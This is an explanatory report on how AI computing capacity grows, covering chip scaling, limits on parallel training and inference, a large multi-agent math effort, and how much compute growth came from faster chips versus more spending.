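### Are transistors still shrinking?

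Transistors are still shrinking, but far too slowly for their density to double every two years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, began volume production of its N2 process in late 2025. Its next full generation, A14, will fit about 23 percent more logic circuits, which perform calculations, into the same area, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026). Mass production should start in the second half of 2028. At that pace, logic density would take nine or ten years to double.

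The steps in between are smaller. In a column for the Japanese site ASCII, 大原 (2026), in *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！*, describes TSMC's A16 process as 7 to 10 percent denser than N2. Its main novelty is delivering power to the transistors from the back of the chip. TSMC plans to offer A13 in 2029, which shrinks the area of an A14 chip by 6 percent. 大原 (2026), in *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！*, calculates that for a large chip of 20 by 30 millimeters, with typical defects, this raises the number of working chips per silicon wafer from 53 to 57. If the wafer costs the same, each working chip becomes 7 percent cheaper.

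Memory on the chip has been even harder to shrink. AI chips keep the data they are about to use in SRAM, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits that usually takes six transistors per bit. Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) reports that one SRAM cell has occupied about 0.021 square micrometers in three successive TSMC generations, N5, N3 and N2. The number of bits per square millimeter has risen slightly, because it also depends on the circuits around the cells. Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* reports an increase of 6 percent from N5 to the N3E version of N3 and 11 percent from N3E to N2. The total gain was 18 percent in roughly five years, whereas doubling every two years would have increased density almost sixfold.

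A14 should bring a larger improvement, increasing density by 28 percent to about 48 million bits per square millimeter, with cells smaller than 0.017 square micrometers. SRAM cells are shrinking again, but slowly by historical standards. For chips after A14, TSMC is working on stacking transistors on top of one another, and it has already built a working SRAM cell this way.

Energy efficiency is improving faster than transistor density. TSMC expects its A14 process to deliver 50 percent more work per unit of energy than N2P, a version of its current process. Higher efficiency lowers the cost of running a chip and lets designers use more transistors before the chip gets too hot, but it does not lower the price of the silicon.

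### What peak figures miss

A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how much work it can do for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent may have hundreds of thousands of tokens of earlier text and results in memory, and the chip must read them to produce each new token. The number of agents a chip can serve depends on how much memory it has, how quickly it can read that memory and how fast it can exchange data with other chips.

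*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for these things. The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applied the index to all AI chips sold to date. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

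Both figures include the effect of buying more chips, so neither measures price-performance. Their ratio shows that each unit of peak capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Most of this gain came from Blackwell chips, which supplied 73 percent of agent capacity but only half of peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a news report on the Russian site iXBT. The index rates one GB300 at eight times an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A GB300 costs around $42,000, about 1.6 times as much as an H100. If an H200 costs the same as an H100, as Epoch AI assumes, the GB300 does about five times as much agent work per dollar, but its advantage in peak computing power is only 2.3-fold.

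That fivefold gain is uncertain, because the index describes what the hardware could do with good software. In a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300s reached only about half the predicted throughput. If H200s come closer to their predicted speed, the GB300's advantage per dollar could fall to about 2.5 times, hardly more than the peak figures imply. More tests on running systems would help, such as those by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

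Agent capacity will probably grow more slowly. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity cannot keep growing 4.6-fold a year if additions grow only 3.3-fold. The next generation of chips is also a smaller improvement. Epoch AI expects a Rubin chip to do 2.2 times the agent work of a GB300, which does eight times that of an H200.

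Nvidia's figures for Rubin are much higher. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 systems, based on the company's measurements with coding agents. Epoch AI's estimate is per chip and Nvidia's is per megawatt, but that can explain only a small part of the gap, because a Rubin chip would have to use about a fourteenth of a GB300's power for both to hold under the same conditions. Most of the difference must therefore come from the choice of workload, the software and the response speed each agent requires.

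## What became of rising processor speed, and can a larger cluster replace it?

Until about 2004, most old programs ran faster on a new computer without any changes. The new processor carried out the same steps in the same order, but more of them each second. A cluster's processors instead carry out many steps at the same time, which helps only if those steps do not depend on one another's results. A project with a hundred times more money can buy a hundred times more processors, but each one runs at about the same speed.

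### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For three decades engineers could pack more and faster transistors onto a chip without making it hotter. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues explained why in 1974. They considered a transistor whose dimensions and voltage all shrink by the same factor. The smaller transistor holds less charge and switches sooner, so the processor can run through more cycles each second. The power it uses is

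**P = C × V² × F**

where C is the capacitance (the charge the transistor must move for each volt), V is the voltage and F is the clock frequency. The table shows what happens when engineers shrink every dimension by 30 percent and raise the frequency by 40 percent, with and without the matching cut in voltage.

| Quantity after one generation, relative to before | Voltage also falls 30% | Voltage stays the same |
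|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

When transistors shrink and their voltage falls too, twice as many fit into the same area and run 40 percent faster, yet the chip gives off no more heat. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005 because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage grows quickly as the voltage at which it switches on gets lower. With the voltage nearly fixed, raising the frequency at the old rate would have doubled the heat per unit of area each generation.

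Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in May 2004. The fastest ordinary processors have run at roughly 4 to 6 billion cycles per second since then. If the frequency had kept rising by 40 percent every two years from 4 billion in 2004, it would now be about 160 billion.

Transistor counts kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. GPUs have thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. A rich buyer cannot bring back the old trend in serial speed, because doubling a chip's frequency generally takes a higher voltage, and if the voltage also has to double, the chip uses eight times as much power.

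### Amdahl's law

Nearly every program has some steps that must follow one another. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that these steps limit what extra processors can do. Let s be the share of the running time that they take on a single processor, and let N processors divide the rest of the work evenly. Then

**Speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)**

If 5 percent of the work is serial, 100 processors give a speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17. Adding more processors doesn't shorten the serial 5 percent, so the program can never run more than 20 times faster than on one processor.

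| Serial share | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

A project can therefore buy more parallel capacity but hardly any more serial speed. Amdahl's law describes a job of fixed size, but a project with more processors often takes on a bigger job. If only the parallel part grows, the serial share shrinks, and a larger cluster can finish a much bigger job in the same time, even if it could not finish the original job much sooner. How far a larger cluster can replace faster processors in AI depends on how much of the work is serial and whether the serial part grows with the models.

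### Larger batches and fewer steps

A training run is a sequence of steps. In each step, the model makes predictions for a batch of text, and the training program calculates how to change every parameter to improve the predictions on average across the batch. Chips can share the work within a step by each taking part of the batch, but they cannot begin the next step until the current one has finished, because the next step starts from the changed parameters.

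More chips can still shorten the run if each step handles a larger batch. A run on 10 trillion tokens takes 2.5 million steps with batches of 4 million tokens, and 250,000 steps with batches of 40 million. This works as long as the larger batch allows a proportionally larger change to the parameters at each step. That change is based on an average over the batch, which is noisy when the batch is small and becomes more accurate as text is added. Once the average is accurate enough, more text hardly changes it.

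McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with one equation:

**(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1**

S is the number of steps a run takes to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples it processes. S_min is the smallest number of steps that could reach that level, and E_min is the smallest number of examples. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples.

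| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Suppose a project starts with a batch a tenth of the critical size and has enough chips to keep the time per step constant as the batch grows. Increasing the batch tenfold makes the run 5.5 times faster and uses 1.8 times as much computing. Another tenfold increase makes the run only 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times as much computing.

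McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the critical size that takes little compute, based on how much the desired changes differ between examples. On eight tasks, including image recognition and video games, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. But *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that its estimates were several orders of magnitude too low for language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Merrill and colleagues measured the critical size directly by continuing to train partly trained models at several batch sizes and checking which sizes made the model worse after 2 billion tokens.

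They found that the critical batch size began near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. They then trained a new 1-billion-parameter model, starting with a small batch and increasing it later. This run took 43 percent fewer steps than the original and produced a slightly better model. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, also found that model size has little effect on the critical batch size, but that it grows with the amount of training data. Since larger models are usually trained on more data, their developers can probably use somewhat larger batches.

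The limit also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns the averaged result into changes to the parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, compares the usual optimizer, AdamW, with two newer ones, Muon and SOAP. On a 30-billion-parameter model, Muon with batches of 75 million tokens roughly matched AdamW with batches of 25 million, in about a third as many steps. Muon scored 74.0 against AdamW's 73.4 on the general knowledge test MMLU, 61.9 against 62.2 on coding, and 81.5 against 79.7 on mathematics. In another comparison, Muon and SOAP remained stable with batches of 100 million tokens.

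That result may not hold for every model. Khona and colleagues tested the largest batches on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In the 30-billion-parameter model, a token goes to 6 of 128 experts, so each expert gets only a small part of the batch and is easier to train. The experiments were also about two thousand times smaller than the run that produced Grok-3. Still, they suggest that better algorithms can turn some serial work into parallel work, which a bigger budget alone cannot do.

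### When the project runs out of new text

All these measurements assume that the model sees most of its training text only once. If new text runs out, developers have to repeat what they have, and the best batch size becomes smaller. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same billion tokens did best with batches of about 260,000 tokens. Batches of 2.1 million tokens gave worse results on new text, probably because the noise in small batches keeps a model from memorizing its training data. When training was limited to 32,000 steps, 16 GPUs using a small batch produced a better model than 64 GPUs using a large one.

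Min extrapolated this to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion different tokens. Learning nearly everything the model could from that text would take about 214 passes through it, or 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step, the run would occupy only 6,144 H100s but would last 22.6 years. Dividing the model among eight times as many chips would make the run 3.75 times faster, but it would still take six years. In Min's simulation, dividing the model further gives no more speed.

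Min offers these numbers only as an illustration, since the experiments covered at most 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion unique tokens. A developer could also use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model. But a project with plenty of chips and too little text could run short of time.

### How far chips can divide the work

Even with a large enough batch, chips need to exchange data. Besides dividing the batch, developers can divide the arithmetic within each layer, or assign different layers or different experts to different chips. Each method makes the pieces of work smaller and adds communication. An H100 stays fully busy only when it multiplies tables with at least about 900 rows and columns, because with smaller ones it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

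Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month run can get before such waiting becomes serious. With H100s, utilization starts to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Beyond that, adding chips still increases speed, but each one contributes less.

A harder limit comes from delays that no number of chips can remove. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a multiplication and the communication that goes with it take at least 9 millionths of a second. Each layer in their simplified model needs two multiplications when the model makes its predictions and two more when the program works out the changes, so

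**Shortest run = (tokens / batch size) × 4 × layers × delay**

A step through 100 layers takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At most 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months, so with 4 million tokens in each batch, the run can process almost 9 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, this allows a run of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

These limits don't constrain most projects. A project that raises its budget a hundredfold to go from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP remains far below both. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars, so projects should run out of money before the second limit matters. The companies with the largest runs are closer to the first limit, 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If their runs continue to grow fivefold a year from Grok-3's 10^26 FLOP in 2025, they will reach it around 2028, unless the companies also let runs last longer.

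The estimates are very sensitive to batch size and depth. The largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so a batch of 17 million tokens, the size Merrill and colleagues measured, would raise the limit about 18-fold, and a batch of 100 million about 600-fold. For a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, the 600-fold gain falls to about 60-fold under the same formula. Shallower, wider models would also help, but researchers know little about how much performance such models would lose.

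Better hardware helps mainly if several of its parts improve together. The estimates below are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

| H100 cluster in the simulation | Run size at which utilization starts to fall |
|---|---|
| As sold | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Fast links between all chips, not only those in one server | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
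| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |

The simulation leaves out chip and server failures, which become more frequent as clusters grow, so real clusters will probably perform worse than simulated ones with the same hardware.

Reinforcement learning adds another wait, because the model has to write its own attempts at a task before it can learn from their results. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines whether larger batches can shorten this training on a fixed set of chips. They can speed up the writing, since a chip can often produce twice as many attempts in less than twice the time, but the work of learning from the attempts grows roughly in proportion to their length and number.

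### How fast one model can write

During training, a model can process a whole passage at once because the text already exists. When it writes, it must finish each token before starting the next. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers and a passage of 32,768 tokens. In training, the model predicts the whole passage in 96 steps, one per layer. Writing the passage takes 96 steps for every token, or more than 3 million in total.

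Most of that time goes into reading memory. For each token, the chip has to read every parameter the model uses. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so reading them all takes about 21 milliseconds, which limits one chip to at most 48 tokens per second for any one user. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.07 milliseconds. Companies therefore serve many users at once, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for every user. This lowers the cost per token but does not speed up any one user's answer.

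Several chips can share the reading, but then they have to exchange results in every layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each exchange takes about 10 millionths of a second among eight GPUs in one server. If a model has 80 layers and needs two exchanges in each, the exchanges add about 1.6 milliseconds per token.

| H100s working on one answer | Reading parameters | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
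|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | none | 48 |
| 8 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 240 |
| 100 | 0.2 ms | 1.6 ms | 550 |
| No limit | 0 ms | 1.6 ms | 625 |

These figures are upper limits, and the last two rows are especially optimistic because communication takes longer among more chips. Even at these limits, 100 times as many chips produce the answer less than 12 times faster.

Faster chips will help less than their peak speeds suggest. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic in Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed increases about 130-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth about 8-fold.

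A project can avoid most of the reading time by keeping the parameters in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip. An H100 has only about 120 million bytes of SRAM, so the 70-billion-parameter model would fill almost 600 H100s. Chips designed for fast inference have much more SRAM, but each layer still has to wait for the one before it. Developers can also reduce the reading time by storing each parameter in fewer bits, or by using models that need fewer parameters for each token.

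### Ten thousand agents on one problem

If a project cannot make one model run much faster, it can run many copies. The largest public test of this approach so far is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop infinite speed. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, under a smooth outside force.

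According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set a new internal model to work on several famous problems on September 1, after hearing rumors that others had solved two of them. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

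Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would do 100 years of work by one agent. The true total is lower because many joined late. If the Euler work began with the first agents and most of the others joined after it, the total was about 43 agent-years. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which is 41 tokens per second for each agent if spread over the full 100 agent-years. Their actual writing speed was probably higher, since they also ran code and joined at different times.

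A single agent would have needed to write 410,000 tokens per second to produce as much text in 88 hours. At 625 tokens per second, the speed in the last row of the table, it would have produced about 200 million tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the total. OpenAI could use that much computing in four days only by running many agents in parallel.

The cost was small for a large company. OpenAI executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would have cost $6.5 million at that price. The project also fits the argument for buying ahead, since a promising result led to far more computing within days, although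 OpenAI moved capacity it already had instead of buying more.

It is harder to say how much of the success came from the number of agents, because OpenAI also switched to a version of the model with more training during the work, and its staff used a coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. Nobody has reported the same attempt with 1,000 agents, which might have taken ten times as long, taken only a little longer, or failed. The result also doesn't show that 10,000 agents can do in four days whatever one agent could do in a century, because a single agent could build on its own results for the whole century.

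### What copies can and cannot speed up

Running more copies of a model helps most when a problem allows many separate attempts and a success is easy to recognize. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 1,000 of them have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 10,000 are almost certain to. This is Moravec's point about needing enough lottery tickets. Searching for a proof suits this approach because Lean can check any proof the agents find, and so does looking for software flaws, because each agent can take a different part of the code. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not fully independent, and adding copies will not help if none of them can find the missing idea.

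Copies help least when each task needs the result of the one before. The Lean stage at OpenAI could not start until there was a proof to check. It took 17 of the project's 105 hours, so if nothing could shorten it, finding the proof instantly would have made the project only about six times faster.

Physical experiments often impose longer waits. Suppose a research project needs 30 week-long experiments, each depending on the previous result, plus 70 weeks of thinking by one agent. If 100 agents can divide the thinking perfectly, they finish it in less than a week, but the project still takes almost 31 weeks. That is 3.3 times faster than the 100 weeks it would take with one agent.

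Many experiments in AI research are training runs, so a larger cluster can shorten some of them and run many others at the same time. This works well when researchers can test their ideas on small models. But when they need the result of a three-month run before they can design the next one, even ten thousand agents have to wait three months.

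## How much of AI's compute growth came from better chips, and how much from more of them?

Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute used for the largest training runs since 2018. The rest came from using more chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI worked this out by fitting separate trends to chip speed, chip count and run length for 63 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

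| Source of growth | Growth factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Orders of magnitude per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 0.15 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 0.23 | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 0.18 | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.65 | | 0.56 | |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 | 0.62 | |

Because the three factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. A factor of 1.41 is 0.15 orders of magnitude, which is 27 percent of the total of 0.56.

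Chips became 1.41 times faster each year, doubling in speed every two years, the same rate as Moore's law, though part of that gain came from matrix circuits and shorter number formats. Over six years, faster chips alone would have made the largest training runs 8 times bigger, but the runs grew 4.17-fold a year and became about 5,000 times bigger.

The product of the three factors is lower than the direct estimate because of missing data. Developers may reveal how many chips they used but not for how long, or the reverse, so each trend comes from a different subset of the models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, slightly faster than the direct estimate. Leaving out utilization is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, since it would have lowered this figure too. Among the 22 models with known utilization, it rose by about 10 percent a year, which would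 make it a fourth source of compute growth, accounting for about 7 percent of the total.

The shares change little when Epoch AI looks at the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10. For the top 5, the share from the number of chips is somewhat higher, at 48 percent. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, probably because the longer period includes more of the switch to Tensor Cores and 16-bit numbers.

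Run length cannot keep contributing a third of the growth, because a developer that starts a very long run is overtaken by others who start later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year on its longer-term trend. Together they double what a dollar can achieve every six months. For a developer with a deadline, the formula gives a best run length of six months divided by 0.69, or 8.6 months. If run length keeps growing 1.4-fold a year, as it has for the largest language models since 2020, it will reach that limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029. Once run length stops growing, the number of chips would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold to compensate.

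### Spending grew faster than the number of chips

Faster chips also cost more, so a project on a constant budget could not have gained the full 27 percent by replacing its old chips with the same number of new ones. Separating the effect of money from that of technology requires comparing compute with cost.

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems built from 2019 to early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's top ten when they began operating. Performance with 16-bit numbers grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had seven times as many chips, each seven to eight times as fast, so its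 performance was more than 50 times Summit's.

Measured in chips, the growth came equally from using more chips and using faster ones. Measured in money, 70 percent of the growth came from higher spending and 30 percent from cheaper computing. These shares compare, on a logarithmic scale, the 1.9-fold yearly rise in hardware costs after inflation with the 2.5-fold yearly growth in compute. The two splits differ because the hardware cost per chip, including servers and networks, rose by about 19 percent a year.

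The even split also depends on the number format used to measure chip speed. If each chip is rated in its fastest format (32, 16 or 8 bits), Epoch AI finds that speed per chip grew 1.8-fold a year and the number of chips 1.5-fold. The cost data are even less precise. Pilz and colleagues expect 90 percent of their estimates for individual systems to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

Scientific supercomputers show how fast performance grows when budgets rise slowly. Pilz and colleagues cite figures showing that the performance of the world's fastest scientific supercomputer rose 45 percent a year from 1994 to 2023, doubling every 1.9 years. Governments paid for most of these machines. Among leading AI supercomputers, performance grew 2.7-fold a year for those owned by companies and 1.9-fold for those owned by governments and universities.

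The supercomputer data fit the decomposition of training runs fairly well. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year and run length grew 1.53-fold, which together give 3.8-fold growth, close to the 4.2-fold growth of training compute. Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed, so companies could enlarge a run considerably without buying a new machine.

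### Why the cost estimates differ

Training costs rose faster than the cost of supercomputers. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of a top-ten training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. This amortized cost covers energy and the value the hardware loses during the run. The hardware loses about 32 percent of its value a year, so a $100 million cluster loses about $8 million during a three-month run. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million by this measure, but the hardware it ran on cost about $800 million to buy.

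Longer runs raise the amortized cost of hardware without raising its purchase price, which is one reason Pilz and colleagues give for the difference between the 2.4-fold and 1.9-fold figures. Their other reason, rising staff costs, does not apply because the 2.4-fold figure excludes staff. Run length cannot fully explain the difference either, because Cottier and colleagues estimated that the purchase cost of the hardware used for each run rose 2.5-fold a year.

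The different starting points probably explain much of the rest. AI developers were still using fairly small clusters in 2016, so their spending grew from a low base. The supercomputer data begin in 2019 with government machines such as Summit, which already cost about $200 million.

Google does not sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost to make, which adds more uncertainty. Excluding models trained on TPUs, amortized costs rose about threefold a year. Renting the same chips at public cloud prices would have cost about twice as much on average, but rental costs rose at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

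In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year. This is close to the 3.4-fold growth expected if compute grows fivefold a year and prices follow their current trend. The table shows how much of the growth in compute came from higher spending and how much from cheaper computing.

| Series | Compute growth per year | Cost growth per year | Share from spending |
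|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 70% |
| Top-ten training runs, compute since 2018, cost 2016–2023 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 61% |
| Largest language models, Epoch AI's 2026 figures | 5 | 3.5 | 78% |

The middle row is the least reliable because its compute and cost figures cover different years. In the rows for training runs, spending includes the cost of running chips for longer. In all three rows, higher spending contributed much more to compute growth than cheaper computing did.

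### The largest data centers

Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. It based this on the sites that had held the record up to then. The last two entries below come from Epoch AI's later estimates and are dated by when it made them.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
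|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
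| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| August 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million |

The trend line would have reached about 1.35 million in November 2026, so Colossus 2 is slightly ahead of it. Colossus 2's growth since August may partly be a change in the estimate, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* in August and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* in November both listed 946 megawatts of power for the site's computers. New Carlisle has more power, about 1,037 megawatts, but its chips do less computing per watt.

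Most of the increase came from using more chips. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, and a B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so its 1.5 million H100-equivalents are roughly 650,000 chips. The number of chips grew 6.5-fold and the speed of each grew 2.3-fold, so the number of chips accounts for about two-thirds of the growth on a log scale.

The growth rate is based on few data points, and Epoch AI estimated many of them from satellite images, permits and company statements. When it varied the capacities and dates at random within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Growth may also slow soon. The largest site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which implies growth of only about 2.2-fold a year from November 2026.

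A data center's capacity can also differ from the size of a training run. The owner may divide the site among several jobs or customers, and a developer can connect several sites for one run, although this is still uncommon.

### When training compute left the Moore rate

Until about 2010, training compute grew at roughly the rate of Moore's law. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a doubling time of 21 months for 19 milestone systems from 1952 to 2010, with a plausible range of 17 to 29 months. Growth then became several times faster as researchers took up deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

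This steady early growth is compatible with Moravec's finding that the computers available to AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because researchers could increase training compute by letting their programs run longer. Sevilla and colleagues' trend rises from about 30,000 operations in 1952 to roughly 80 billion in 1990, and a 1-MIPS machine could do 80 billion operations in about a day. The comparison is rough, since some estimates for early systems may be wrong by a factor of ten.

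OpenAI drew attention to the faster growth in 2018 with *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis widely known as "AI and Compute". It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained for five to six days on two gaming GPUs. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017 that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 300,000 times as much compute.

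OpenAI attributed the growth in AI compute mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most of the results it examined from 2012 to 2014 used 1 to 8 GPUs, while large projects from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. The chips became only about five times faster between those periods. Larger batches, faster connections and specialized chips then let projects use more hardware at once.

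The tenfold rate did not last. If it had continued after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run in mid-2020 would have used about 400 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, the largest language model at that time, used only 1.5 times as much. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov concluded from this comparison that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years.

Sevilla and colleagues argued that both estimates mixed two groups of models. The compute used to train most models had doubled about every six months since 2010. From late 2015, large companies trained a few models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the others, and compute in this group grew more slowly. OpenAI's 15 systems ranged from small academic projects to AlphaGo Zero, so its trend included the jump between the groups, while Lyzhov's trend began after the jump.

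| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known results | 1959–2012 | 2 years | 1.4 |
| OpenAI | Largest runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21 months | 1.5 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 |
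| Epoch AI | Top ten at release | 2010–2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Top ten at release | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI | Largest language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 |

In 2024 Epoch AI dropped the division into two groups and tracked the ten largest models at any given time. It found that their growth had slowed around 2018. The 4.2-fold rate since then excludes AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master, which used unusually large amounts of compute to play practice games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3-fold. The revisions changed the estimated speed of the modern trend a great deal, but every estimate in the table is well above the Moore rate.

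Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that researchers before 2018 used little of the computing available to them, so once deep learning worked, they could scale up quickly on existing hardware. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. If this is right, deep learning fits the scenario in the participant's reply to Grace, where extra hardware becomes valuable once researchers have a method that can use it. Even so, the expansion took years and many improvements in parallel training.

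### What the data leave out

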